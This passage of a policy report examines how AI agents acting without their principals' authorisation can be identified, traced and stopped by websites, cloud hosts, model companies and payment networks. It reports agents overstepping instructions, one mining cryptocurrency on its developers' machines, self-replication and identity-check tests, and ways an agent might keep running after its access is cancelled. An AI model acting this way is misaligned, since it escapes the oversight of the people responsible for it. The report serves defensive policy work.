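| KYAPay token | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only that a verified person or company stands behind the agent |
| Workload credential | Yes | Which running program | The cloud account it runs under | No |
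| Delegated access token | Yes | Usually | The user who granted it | Partly, if the user set limits in advance |
| Language-model test | Only whether a language model is taking part | No | No | No |
| China's agent-identity layer | Yes | Yes | Only a legal authority can find out | No |

### One signed request from start to finish

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by the name a program gives and the internet address it comes from. Neither is reliable, because a program can give any name and a cloud company's customers use the company's addresses. Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

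Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already uses the method to recognise "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines these as agents that generally take direction from an end user, comply with Cloudflare's policy and run on a platform that signs their requests.

Suppose the shopkeeper who wanted to compare server prices uses an agent on such a platform, and the agent visits a hosting company's website.

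1. The platform has already created a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check them, at a web address it controls.
2. The platform may also register with companies that check signatures for websites. Fingerprint, which sells bot detection, tells applicants to allow one to two weeks. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a standard card on which the platform would describe its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect.
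3. When the agent asks for the price page, the platform attaches a signature, the address of its public keys and a note of which key it used and when the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. The signature covers at least the name of the website, so it is not valid at a different host.
4. The hosting company, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It stores the key for later requests.
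5. The hosting company decides what to do with the result. It can admit the agent, limit its requests or block every request that comes with that key address.
6. To change keys, the platform publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one.
7. If someone steals the private key, the platform removes the matching public key. It has no channel for warning the hosts, so each host may accept the stolen key until its stored copy expires.

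A host may keep accepting a stolen key after the platform removes it, because the host stores a copy. In the draft's sample settings, that copy lasts one day. If a host fetched the key at 9.55 and the platform removed it at 10.00, the host could accept the thief's signatures until 9.55 the next morning. Meunier and Major acknowledge that removing a key does not revoke it and that their protocol has no way to revoke keys. The host can block the platform's address as soon as it hears of the theft, but that also blocks every other agent that signs under the same address.

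Few websites receive many signed requests yet. In August 2026, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* described request signing as "still niche on the open web", although OpenAI was signing requests and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai were checking them.

### Why a valid signature does not show permission

The platform's software computes a signature from the private key and parts of the request. If the signature is valid, someone who held the key signed those parts. The signature does not depend on the shopkeeper's instructions. If the agent stops comparing prices and fills in the order form for a €40 server, the platform signs that request too, and the signature also passes the host's check.

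Meunier and Major state explicitly that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them from one visit to the next. It does not stop an operator from starting again under a new address.

The word "authorised" causes some confusion because it can refer to permission from different parties. According to Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth Implementation*, an agent that registers "becomes an authorized bot", which Fingerprint will not flag as malicious. Fingerprint grants this authorisation, and the agent's principal may not know about it. Amazon's pop-up message about Muse used the word in a similar way. A provider that receives a report about an "authorised" or "unauthorised" agent should find out whose permission the report refers to.

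### Tokens that name a principal

A KYAPay token, a small signed file that an agent presents to a website, comes closer to a full KYA check. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026), a November 2026 draft that the IETF has not adopted, describes the format. A company called the issuer first runs a KYC check on the person or business behind the agent, known as the principal. It then signs a token containing verified details of the principal, the agent and the platform that hosts the agent. A service can use the token to open an account in the principal's name, and can block a user who misbehaves without blocking the platform's other customers.

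Each service receives a different identifier for the same customer, and services cannot match these identifiers without the issuer's help. This protects customers from tracking, but a host that has refused an agent cannot use the identifier to warn other hosts. A shared list of the kind discussed earlier would therefore need the issuer's cooperation.

*Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) says the token should answer the question "did a verified human authorize this agent?" For the shopkeeper's agent the answer is yes, but the shopkeeper authorised it only to compare prices, and the token would be just as valid on the order form. With the token, the host would at least know whom to ask about the order.

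The token is also only as reliable as the issuer's information. Agarwal and Jones accept that confidence in the details about the agent itself "varies dramatically" between types of agent. An issuer that verified a start-up in March may not know that the start-up closed in May, and an ownerless agent could then keep presenting tokens that name the defunct company.

### Workload credentials and delegated permission

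Large computing systems give their own programs a different kind of credential, called a workload credential. A workload is one running copy of a program, and the system issues it a short-lived certificate after checking where and how it runs. These certificates can distinguish thousands of copies of one agent running at the same time. Otsuka and colleagues consider workload credentials the most mature part of agent identity.

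A workload credential identifies which program is running but does not guarantee what the program will do next. The agent ROME could have held a valid credential while it mined cryptocurrency on its developers' machines.

According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. When several agents share a key, the provider sees one customer and cannot tell which agent made a request, and the customer may not be able to either.

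*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), separates authenticating the agent from recording what the user has delegated to it. Agents often log in as their users, so the service cannot tell the two apart. The paper recommends tokens that identify the agent and the user separately and state what the agent may do on the user's behalf. The common OAuth standard already supports a simple form of this delegation. For example, a user can let an app read a calendar but not change it.

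A delegated token can help a provider check an agent's permissions because the principal has recorded them in a form that the provider's software can read. If the shopkeeper's token allowed the agent only to read prices, the host's system would reject the order.

Authorisation tokens work best when one user gives one agent a narrow task. An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, which ought to receive fewer permissions than the first. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain of delegation. Agents that use a browser as a person does, by clicking on pages, bypass the tokens. People also tire of granting permissions. South expects users who face thousands of requests to approve them by reflex, so an agent could hold a permission that its user granted without reading.

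Banks are used to recording who may approve what, but they have no common way to do this for agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do in a form that others can test. It proposes a profile for each agent that lists its permitted and prohibited types of action, how independently it works, where it may operate and what controls contain it. Changing the agent's model, adding tools or widening its credentials can void the profile. The paper is a working draft for financial institutions, but a hosting company could use such a profile to check an agent's order against the limits its principal had set.

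### Testing for a language model

Some services now welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts, which can flood them with junk at almost no cost. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) looked for evidence that a language model is taking part in an exchange. They point out that a script can use an agent's credentials, so valid credentials do not show that a model is involved.

In the first experiment, a program filled a story template with random names and values and asked a question about the story. The program could compute the answer from the values it had chosen, but the visitor had to understand the story. Eight language models answered 96.5 per cent of these challenges correctly, and a challenge used about 1,650 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) on average.

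The second experiment did not require visitors to pass a challenge. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to shopping sites by twelve people, six kinds of script and three kinds of agent, and trained four classifiers on features that a website can observe. The classifiers averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy on shopping tasks that were not in their training data.

Neither experiment was about unauthorised agents. An unauthorised agent would pass the challenge because it runs on a language model, and the shopkeeper's agent would pass both before and after it placed the order. Analysing behaviour is more useful to a host that wants to know whether a person or a program is filling in its form, but twelve people are a small sample of the public.

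### China's agent-identity layer

The methods so far give a service information when an agent makes a request. Attribution starts later and traces something an agent has done to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that only attribution has legal force, because someone who has been harmed needs a defendant. They describe a national system in China that allows attribution without telling services who an agent's principal is. All four work for organisations involved in the system. They report no results from its use because they wrote before its public launch, which was planned for the third quarter of 2026.

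A person who wants to link an agent to their identity first proves that identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a facial check. The ministry sends a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's planning commission. The Center links that number to the agent's public key and issues a credential. When a service asks for proof, the agent uses the credential to show that it is linked to a verified principal, and the service keeps a record.

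If the agent later causes harm, a legal authority can require the Center to hand over the reference number, and then require the ministry to match it to a name. Neither body alone can identify the principal. Their separation depends on law and organisation, however, and He and colleagues concede that a state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone in the system.

In practice, the trace may lead to someone who merely lent their name. If an agent's helpers share its key, the trace leads to the whole group and cannot show which agent acted.

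No Chinese law requires principals to link their agents, according to He and colleagues, and the system does not prohibit unlinked agents. But services may demand the credential, and the more services do so, the more pressure principals face to link their agents. If most hosts and payment companies demanded it, unlinked agents would be hard to operate, even though no law required anyone to refuse them. The state would still have played a large part, because it runs the registry and the identity checks.

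A host that suspects an agent of exceeding its instructions would normally ask the customer. It cannot do so if all it has is a credential that keeps the customer anonymous, because only a legal authority can then find out who the customer is. The credential may also be of limited use abroad. He et al. expect countries with strong courts to reject tracing requests from countries without them, and the market for agents to split between the two groups.

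### What RepliBench found about identity checks

KYAPay and China's system both depend on someone checking a principal's identity at the start. In 2025 AISI tested whether AI agents could pass such a check. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, measures the abilities an agent would need to copy itself and keep operating without human help. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, installing copies on new machines and keeping them running.

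*RepliBench*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested five models on 20 families of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 families, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. According to AISI's web page on *RepliBench*, every model failed the simulated know-your-customer check. AISI expected that to change soon, since image generators had improved after the tests.

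These results are now out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave success rates above 60 per cent for two leading models on self-replication tests in simplified settings. The false identities that an agent created on GitHub in July 2026 do not show how a current model would do against a bank's identity check, because GitHub does not ask new users for identity documents. But a provider should not assume that models will still fail as they did in 2025, and should ask an issuer when it last tested its checks against current models.

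### A hundred agents among a million sign-ups

A provider without reliable credentials may turn to a detector, which scores each sign-up by how suspicious it looks. Suppose a hosting company receives 1,000,000 sign-ups, 100 of them from unauthorised agents, and its detector catches 95 per cent of these agents but wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate customers. It would flag 95 unauthorised agents and 9,999 legitimate customers. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

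| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised agents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate customers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sign-ups | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flags, 95 are correct, which is less than 1 per cent. If the company refused every flagged sign-up automatically, it would turn away about 105 legitimate customers for each unauthorised agent it stopped.

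A detector that caught all 100 agents would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because most flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut its false alarms from one customer in 100 to about one in 10,500. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate in the example may be too optimistic. Xu and Li's classifiers were wrong on about 4 per cent of visits, and they only had to distinguish agents from people and scripts, which is easier than also judging whether an agent was authorised.

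A flag is therefore a poor reason to refuse someone, but it may be a good reason to check further. If a second detector were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first's, both would flag about 90 agents and 100 customers, so nearly half of those flagged twice would be agents. Real detectors tend to share some errors, though. For example, both may flag a customer who hides their location for privacy.

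Staff could review the flags instead, but at five minutes each that would take about 840 hours. It would take less staff time to open the flagged accounts with a low spending limit and raise it once the customer confirms their identity. Most customers flagged by mistake would then lose a few minutes.

Automatic refusal makes more sense when the provider has a specific lead. Suppose another company reports an attack, and the technical details narrow the search to 2,000 sign-ups that include all 100 agents. The same detector would flag 95 agents and 19 customers, so more than four in five flags would be correct.

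### Refusing every agent without credentials

A provider could refuse any agent without a credential, rather than use a detector to infer whether the agent has permission. Applicants would know the rule in advance, and a legitimate customer whose agent was refused could obtain a credential and apply again.

Whether this is better depends on how many legitimate agents have credentials. Suppose agents fill in 50,000 of the million sign-up forms and the company can recognise them all. If 10,000 carry a credential, the rule refuses the other 40,000. Even if all 100 unauthorised agents are among them, only one refusal in 400 is correct, which is worse than the detector. If 49,000 carry a credential, the rule refuses 1,000, and up to one in ten refusals is correct. Signing is still rare on the open web, so a general rule of this kind would currently refuse mostly ordinary customers.

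The company also cannot recognise every agent. Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is automated, human or evading anything. The company therefore still needs a detector to apply the rule only to agents, and some of the people it mistakes for agents will have no agent credential to show.

Requiring signed requests would be a weak check, because a platform signs for all its agents, including any that exceed their instructions. A credential that names a verified principal is more useful, particularly against accounts opened under invented names. Like any sign-up check, it does much less against accounts that are hijacked or whose agents exceed their instructions.

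A strict rule would also give power to whoever issues or recognises the credentials. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that signed agents let Cloudflare decide which agents websites accept. A host can limit this power by accepting credentials from several issuers and offering customers another way to prove who they are.

For services where misuse would be harmful, such as renting large numbers of GPUs, the host would do better to require a verified principal from every customer, whether a person or an agent fills in the form. It could leave small accounts open to anyone, with low limits. The host would no longer have to guess whether a visitor is software, and it would have someone to contact about an odd request. The shopkeeper would prove their identity once, and when the agent ordered the €40 server, the host could message the shopkeeper to ask whether to go ahead.

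## What can cloud and model companies do?

The host that rents a server to the shopkeeper's agent owns the machine and can shut it down at any time. A model company supplies the model that chooses the agent's next step, but doesn't control the server. Either company can therefore stop the agent, though they see different parts of what it does and leave different things running after stopping it.

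### What a host can see and stop

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for companies that rent out compute: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying facts about customers and enforcing rules by restricting access. The paper is about developers of the most advanced models, but even a small host can do all four in some form.

Hosts already record which hardware each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Heim and colleagues think a host could probably tell from these records whether a large customer is training a model or running one. The host cannot tell what the model is doing without reading the customer's code or data. Many customers pay for privacy, and some hosts sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the host to read either.

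A small agent that uses a model over the internet is harder still to recognise, because its server runs a light program that sends text and waits for replies, much like an ordinary web application. A sudden change in a customer's usage is more informative. If a customer who has run one server for a year starts ten more overnight in three countries, the host has reason to ask why. Some kinds of traffic also stand out, such as the cryptocurrency mining that led to ROME's detection.

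Usage limits work even if the host hasn't detected the agent. Cloud companies commonly give new accounts a low GPU quota and raise it on request. An agent seeking the thirteen GPUs in the earlier example would have to apply for them, and the host could ask who needed them and what for.

Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as "highly feasible", since hosts control the hardware and do this routinely. They judge that a host cannot yet cut off a particular model wherever it runs, because it would have to see customers' code or data. If someone reports that a named account is running an unauthorised agent, the host can act within minutes. If someone reports only that copies of an agent are somewhere on its servers, the host has to look for indirect traces, such as an internet address that all the copies contact.

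A host can also stop a single machine or reduce its capacity. It should keep the disk, because an investigator can learn a lot from the agent's instructions and notes stored on it. The host's own records of payments, log-in addresses and machine start times may also help connect the agent to a principal.

### What a model company can see and stop

When a model company cancels an agent's access key, the agent's next request to the model fails, and it can make no new decisions until its program has another model to call. But the server keeps running. A website the agent set up stays online, scheduled scripts still run, and any passwords the agent collected remain on the disk. The model company should therefore also tell the server's host, if it can identify the host from the address the requests came from.

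Closing an agent's account may interrupt it for only seconds if the agent holds a second access key. Routing software such as LiteLLM can send requests to models from several companies. Okta, which sells log-in systems, points out that illicit resellers of model access can use such software to keep their service going when a provider closes their accounts. An agent could do the same.

A model company can see what an agent is doing more easily than a host can, because each request contains the agent's instructions and the results of its recent actions. Automated filters could detect an agent that was working out how to hide a server from its owner.

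Resellers make it harder for a provider to see what each customer is doing. One service that Okta investigated, Poison Claude, sold cheap access to Anthropic's models and had 881 registered users. It kept a pool of accounts and passed each customer's requests through one of them. A provider looking at one account could see fragments of several customers' work, and one agent's requests could be spread over several accounts. Okta thinks Poison Claude probably obtained its access through Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells various companies' models. If so, Amazon holds the accounts' sign-up details.

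Some attackers avoid model companies altogether. Techzine reports that Google's threat researchers found a group linked to China running openly published models on hacked machines to escape monitoring. Only the machines' owner or host could stop an unauthorised agent that did the same.

### Customer checks designed for very large customers

The best-known proposal for customer checks on compute is Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It calls on the US government to require compute providers to identify their largest customers and those customers' owners, ask what the compute is for, keep records and report high-risk cases. Providers would add up the calculations each customer buys, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would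 lose access.

Egan and Heim suggest starting the checks at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. They chose a high figure so that the checks would apply to a few companies that could afford them. Treating euros and dollars as equal, the shopkeeper's €40-a-month server would take more than 100,000 years to cost that much. Even thirteen GPUs at an assumed $2.50 an hour each would take about 175 years.

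The threshold is also meant to measure the training of new models, whereas an unauthorised agent mostly needs to run an existing one. Egan and Heim leave the use of compute for running models to later work. *Governing Through the Cloud* likewise concentrates on the largest customers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, where they argue that governments should be able to halt large training runs worldwide.

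Two passages in Egan and Heim's paper bear on small agents. In a footnote, they consider an AI model that seeks more compute to copy itself, and argue that providers should make sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. Later they suggest light identity checks for all cloud customers and a full investigation only for those above the compute threshold. The light checks could catch an agent renting one server under an invented name.

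### What a provider can do without an order

Egan and Heim rely on a government mandate. Heim and colleagues argue that providers should have legal obligations, but also point out that providers can write safety rules into their terms of service and enforce them on their own. Much of both schemes could therefore begin as company policy.

| Measure | What a provider can do through its own terms | What requires a law or government order |
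|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Refuse an account until the applicant passes | Making every competitor apply the same check |
| Monitoring and quotas | Watch billing and network data, and start accounts with low limits | Obliging a provider to monitor customers it would rather leave alone |
| Suspension | Stop a machine or close an account that breaks the terms | Obliging a provider to drop a customer it wants to keep |
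| Records | Keep logs for as long as privacy law allows | Fixing a minimum period for all providers |
| Reports to government | Report some threats voluntarily | Requiring regular reports, or disclosure of customer data that privacy law protects |
| Comparing customers with rivals | Exchange technical details of attacks | Exempting wider exchanges from competition law |

A customer can stay below one provider's threshold by buying from several. To detect this, Egan and Heim propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The method protects privacy but does not resolve the competition problem, so they recommend that US authorities publish guidance on competition.

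A provider that acts alone also risks losing customers to a less demanding competitor. An order would reduce that risk, but only if someone enforced it. Egan and Heim write that US banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. A company's own policy is unlikely to work better if no one enforces it.

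### The US identification rule for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have reached much smaller customers than Egan and Heim's threshold does. It would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run "Customer Identification Programs", according to BIS, the Commerce bureau responsible for it. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and a 2023 executive order on AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, note that the rule's definition of cloud services covered proxy services and domain name resolution as well as rented machines.

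The identity checks were for foreign customers, but providers would first have had to find out which customers were foreign. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, objected that this meant demanding documents from Americans too. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* lists the records providers would have kept on each foreign user, including payment details, a telephone number, and the IP address and time of every log-in. It also argues that the rule would have forced providers to hand over information about some AI customers without legal process, which the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids.

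The rule focused on foreigners, but proof of nationality would also have mattered for stopping unauthorised agents. An agent could have claimed to be American and got through wherever a provider accepted the claim without evidence.

The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers has not taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, still listed it as proposed in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, though he had issued the 2021 order on cyberattacks himself. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since.

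US policy has turned instead to Chinese companies' use of advanced chips. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made certain chip exports to China conditional on "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A broader rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other listed countries.

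The November threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Thirteen such chips would be less than 2 per cent of that. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it helps little with an agent that has no company behind it.

Suppliers can also impose conditions on hosts by contract. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia did this under heavy pressure from Washington, and it is unclear whether the condition works. In principle, a chip seller could similarly require hosts to check the identities of small account holders, which would affect many hosts at once.

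### Current rules on sign-ups and abuse

Some companies' terms already distinguish between an account that software opened for itself and one that a person opened for software. GitHub has long required a human to create each account but allows "machine accounts" that a person sets up and takes responsibility for. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms barred access through bots and scripts except with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. GitHub's approach suits the problem well because it gives the company grounds to close an account that an agent opened itself, while agents with a responsible principal can stay.

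Terms of service only help if someone checks that customers follow them. According to Okta, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would verify some new accounts through Persona, an identity-checking company. Applicants must supply a government-issued document and a live selfie. An agent could no longer pass with just an invented name and an email address, although it might persuade or pay a person to take the check for it. Other accounts would be unaffected.

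Most sign-up controls are built to stop large-scale fraud. Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to register with an AI video company that offered a free trial, all from 251 internet addresses. Okta's technical post gives the period as three years, while *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), by a director of the same Okta team, gives it as one month. Either way, each address averaged more than 400 attempts, so a limit per address would have blocked most of them. Such a limit would barely slow down an agent that needs only one account.

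Okta recommends passkeys, which are log-in credentials tied to a device, and has not yet seen them used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. This is weak evidence that passkeys would stop a capable agent, because Okta sells passkey support and it may be that few of the services it studied required them.

Free credit is easier for a company to control. In July 2026, Amazon was offering new cloud customers $100, and another $100 for completing certain tasks, which would pay for the shopkeeper's server for several months. If a company withheld this credit until customers proved their identity, an agent with no money would lose its easiest source of funds. Legitimate customers could still open an account and pay for the service.

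Companies also act on reports from one another, with mixed results. Okta told Cloudflare that Poison Claude was using Cloudflare's network to hide where its site was hosted, and Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the site. As of 16 July 2026, Cloudflare had declined to act against a second domain that the service used. Okta also notified Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Each company that receives such a report decides for itself whether to act, so an agent that loses one service may keep the others.

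A government-backed agreement could in theory make these responses more consistent. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The terms reported by the Associated Press and Forbes would govern how a signatory manages its own AI, through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of them would restrict which customers it may host. Google, which runs a large cloud business, signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, were not among the six.

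### How quickly companies stop stolen access

There is little direct evidence of how long an unauthorised agent could keep using a hijacked account. Human criminals provide a rough comparison, because they steal the same keys and use the same services as such an agent would. Security researchers call the theft of model access "LLMjacking".

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* summarises several cases that Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant described in November 2026. One thief supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells model access for about $60 a month. The thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. In some attacks, bills reached as much as $1 million before the attackers lost access.

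That is about 17 calls a second, at roughly $2 each. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds makes 2,880 calls in eight hours, so the same number of calls could have run more than 170 agents for the whole period.

Eight hours is how long the burst of calls lasted, not how long anyone took to notice it. Mandiant also tends to see serious cases, because victims call it in when something has gone badly wrong. Still, if half a million calls can go through before someone cancels the key, a few thousand probably can too.

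A single agent might also last much longer than the thief, whose traffic produced an enormous spike. One agent's calls could go unnoticed among those of a large company that uses AI all day. Some criminals already try to avoid notice at first, including one group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. Kirk describes a software architect who discovered $25,000 of unauthorised use when he opened his bill in April.

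Many accounts can be hijacked. Kirk's team examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and posted on Telegram by criminals in August 2026. The team found thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys. A session token keeps a user logged in, so whoever copies it can skip both the password and the second security check.

An unauthorised agent could use the hours before it is discovered to find a replacement for its account. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), criminals who had broken into one organisation's cloud set up a group of agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents changed internet addresses and fixed technical problems without an operator. These agents were working for criminals, but an unauthorised agent could work just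 as fast.

Cancelling the stolen key may not be enough. Mandiant found that some intruders had created extra accounts to get back in, and one had disguised such an account as an internal tool for reducing bills. The host and the customer need to check every key, user and machine added since the break-in and remove any that nobody can explain.

### Who pays while the agent runs

Help Net Security attributes Jet Night's repeated outages to victims who had probably discovered the theft and revoked their keys. Techzine reports that Google says it has also disabled the affected accounts. But customers often have a stronger reason than providers to look for theft, because they usually have to pay for it.

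The host earns money from a hijacked account as long as the victim pays, but it also has reasons to intervene. A small business may be unable to pay a $1 million bill, an angry customer may leave, and the thief may be using chips that the host could have rented to someone else. These reasons are strongest when the bill is very large. They are weak when an agent adds only €40 a month to a company's account, oversteps its instructions, or runs on the prepaid balance of a firm that has closed.

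Providers pay for what customers use during free trials, so they have a direct financial reason to stop fake sign-ups. They may therefore put more effort into blocking fake trial accounts than into finding unauthorised agents in accounts that somebody else is paying for.

A provider could correct this imbalance with contracts that let customers set a firm spending limit and make the provider bear any charges above it, much as banks bear most of the loss from stolen cards. Jet Night's supplier was spending about $125,000 an hour, so a limit of $500 a day would have stopped the calls after roughly 14 seconds if usage was metered without delay. Kirk also advises customers to restrict each key to known internet addresses, so that a stolen key will not work elsewhere. This would not stop an agent already running on the customer's own server.

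A host could also hold unusual changes, such as turning on AI services, until a person at the customer approves them. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were switched off until the intruder used stolen keys to turn them on.

None of this would catch an agent that spent little and changed nothing. To find one, a host could ask every customer twice a year to confirm the keys and machines on their account. The request would have to go to a telephone number or address that the agent could not access. An employee might then notice a server that nobody remembered ordering. If the customer had closed down, nobody would reply, and the host could suspend the account after several warnings, before the agent used up the balance.

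## What can payment companies do?

A payment company can block an agent's payments for its server, though it cannot shut the server down itself. A host that isn't paid will usually suspend the account, even if it doesn't know that the customer is an unauthorised agent. Card networks can also make thousands of banks and millions of shops follow the same rules. They do this through a private compliance regime, in which companies impose rules on one another by contract and penalise violations by cutting off access.

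### How a card network's rules reach a shop

Suppose the shopkeeper pays a host $40 by card. The issuer is the bank that gave the shopkeeper the card. The acquirer is the bank or payment company that accepts card payments for the host. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two. The host sends the card details to its acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines the payment within seconds. If it approves, the money moves later.

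The shopkeeper has a contract with the issuer, the issuer and the acquirer each have one with the network, and the host has one with the acquirer. The host normally has no contract with the network. But the acquirer has promised the network that its merchants will follow the network's rules, so it writes those rules into the host's contract. If the host breaks a rule, the network charges the acquirer, which then charges the host.

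The sums can be large. After intruders broke into the payment systems of Genesco, an American shoe retailer, Visa collected about $13 million from the retailer's two acquirers, which recovered it from Genesco under their contracts. Genesco sued Visa in 2013 to get the money back.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) requires the banks and payment companies in the network to comply fully with its rules, even where no statute requires them to. A member may depart from a rule only as far as compliance would break local law, and it must promptly explain the conflict to Mastercard in writing.

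### Card security and the list of terminated merchants

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) tells companies how to protect card data, for example by encrypting stored card numbers. Nevada has written it into state law, but most merchants follow it because their contracts require it. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012), which publishes the standard, has no power to punish anyone and leaves penalties to the card brands. These penalties include higher processing fees and fines that can recur monthly until the merchant fixes the problem, according to *Compliance and Compliance Programmes*, a chapter in a pocket guide to the standard. The merchant's acquirer imposes the fine, as Help Net Security's *Understanding PCI compliance fines* explains.

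Exclusion is the heavier penalty. When an acquirer drops a merchant for reasons such as fraud or a data breach, it adds the merchant to a shared Mastercard list called MATCH Pro. Other acquirers search the list before they take on a new merchant. They may accept a listed merchant, but many will not. An entry lasts five years. The trade magazine The Green Sheet reports that a merchant can usually get off the list early only if the acquirer added it by mistake or the merchant has since fixed a failure to meet PCI DSS.

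The list covers businesses that receive card payments, so it doesn't affect an agent that only buys hosting. An agent that sold something would need an acquirer, and if that acquirer dropped it for fraud, the next acquirer would probably find it on the list.

A network could use the same contracts to require any merchant that rents out computing power to identify the principal behind each account, and acquirers would have to enforce the rule. No card network appears to have done this. Such a rule would fit the existing system, because Mastercard already has a special registration programme for trades including online gambling, cryptocurrency and high-risk file-storage sites. But the networks have little commercial reason to add hosting, because an agent that pays its bills on time causes no disputed payments and its purchases earn them fees.

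### How a registered agent pays by card

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay extend the networks' rules to AI agents. Both use Web Bot Auth, the method of signing web requests described earlier, but an agent must first register with the network, which then publishes the agent's public key in its own directory. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets each agent before giving it a signing key. Mastercard also verifies agents before they may transact, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025).

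A registered agent labels each signed request as browsing or paying and includes a number that it uses only once, so a copied request will fail. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* lists seven checks that Cloudflare runs on a website's behalf. Cloudflare verifies the signature, and confirms that the label is valid and that nobody has recently used the same number. These checks do not compare the order with what the shopkeeper asked for.

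The agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number. In Mastercard's scheme, the agent can enter its token in an ordinary checkout form, so the shop doesn't have to rebuild its website. The bank can tell from the token that an agent is involved, and the token can limit what the agent spends.

Mastercard's product documentation, quoted in PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, states that "only registered agents can transact", but this holds only for transactions with agent tokens. Nobody can tell from an ordinary card number whether a person or a program typed it, so registration alone does not keep unregistered agents off the card network. Mastercard has recently launched a service that helps banks and merchants assess purchases by any AI agent, registered or not.

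The host decides whether to admit unregistered agents to its website. Cloudflare planned a ready-made setting that would let registered agents through while the host blocked most other automated traffic.

### A signed record of what the agent may buy

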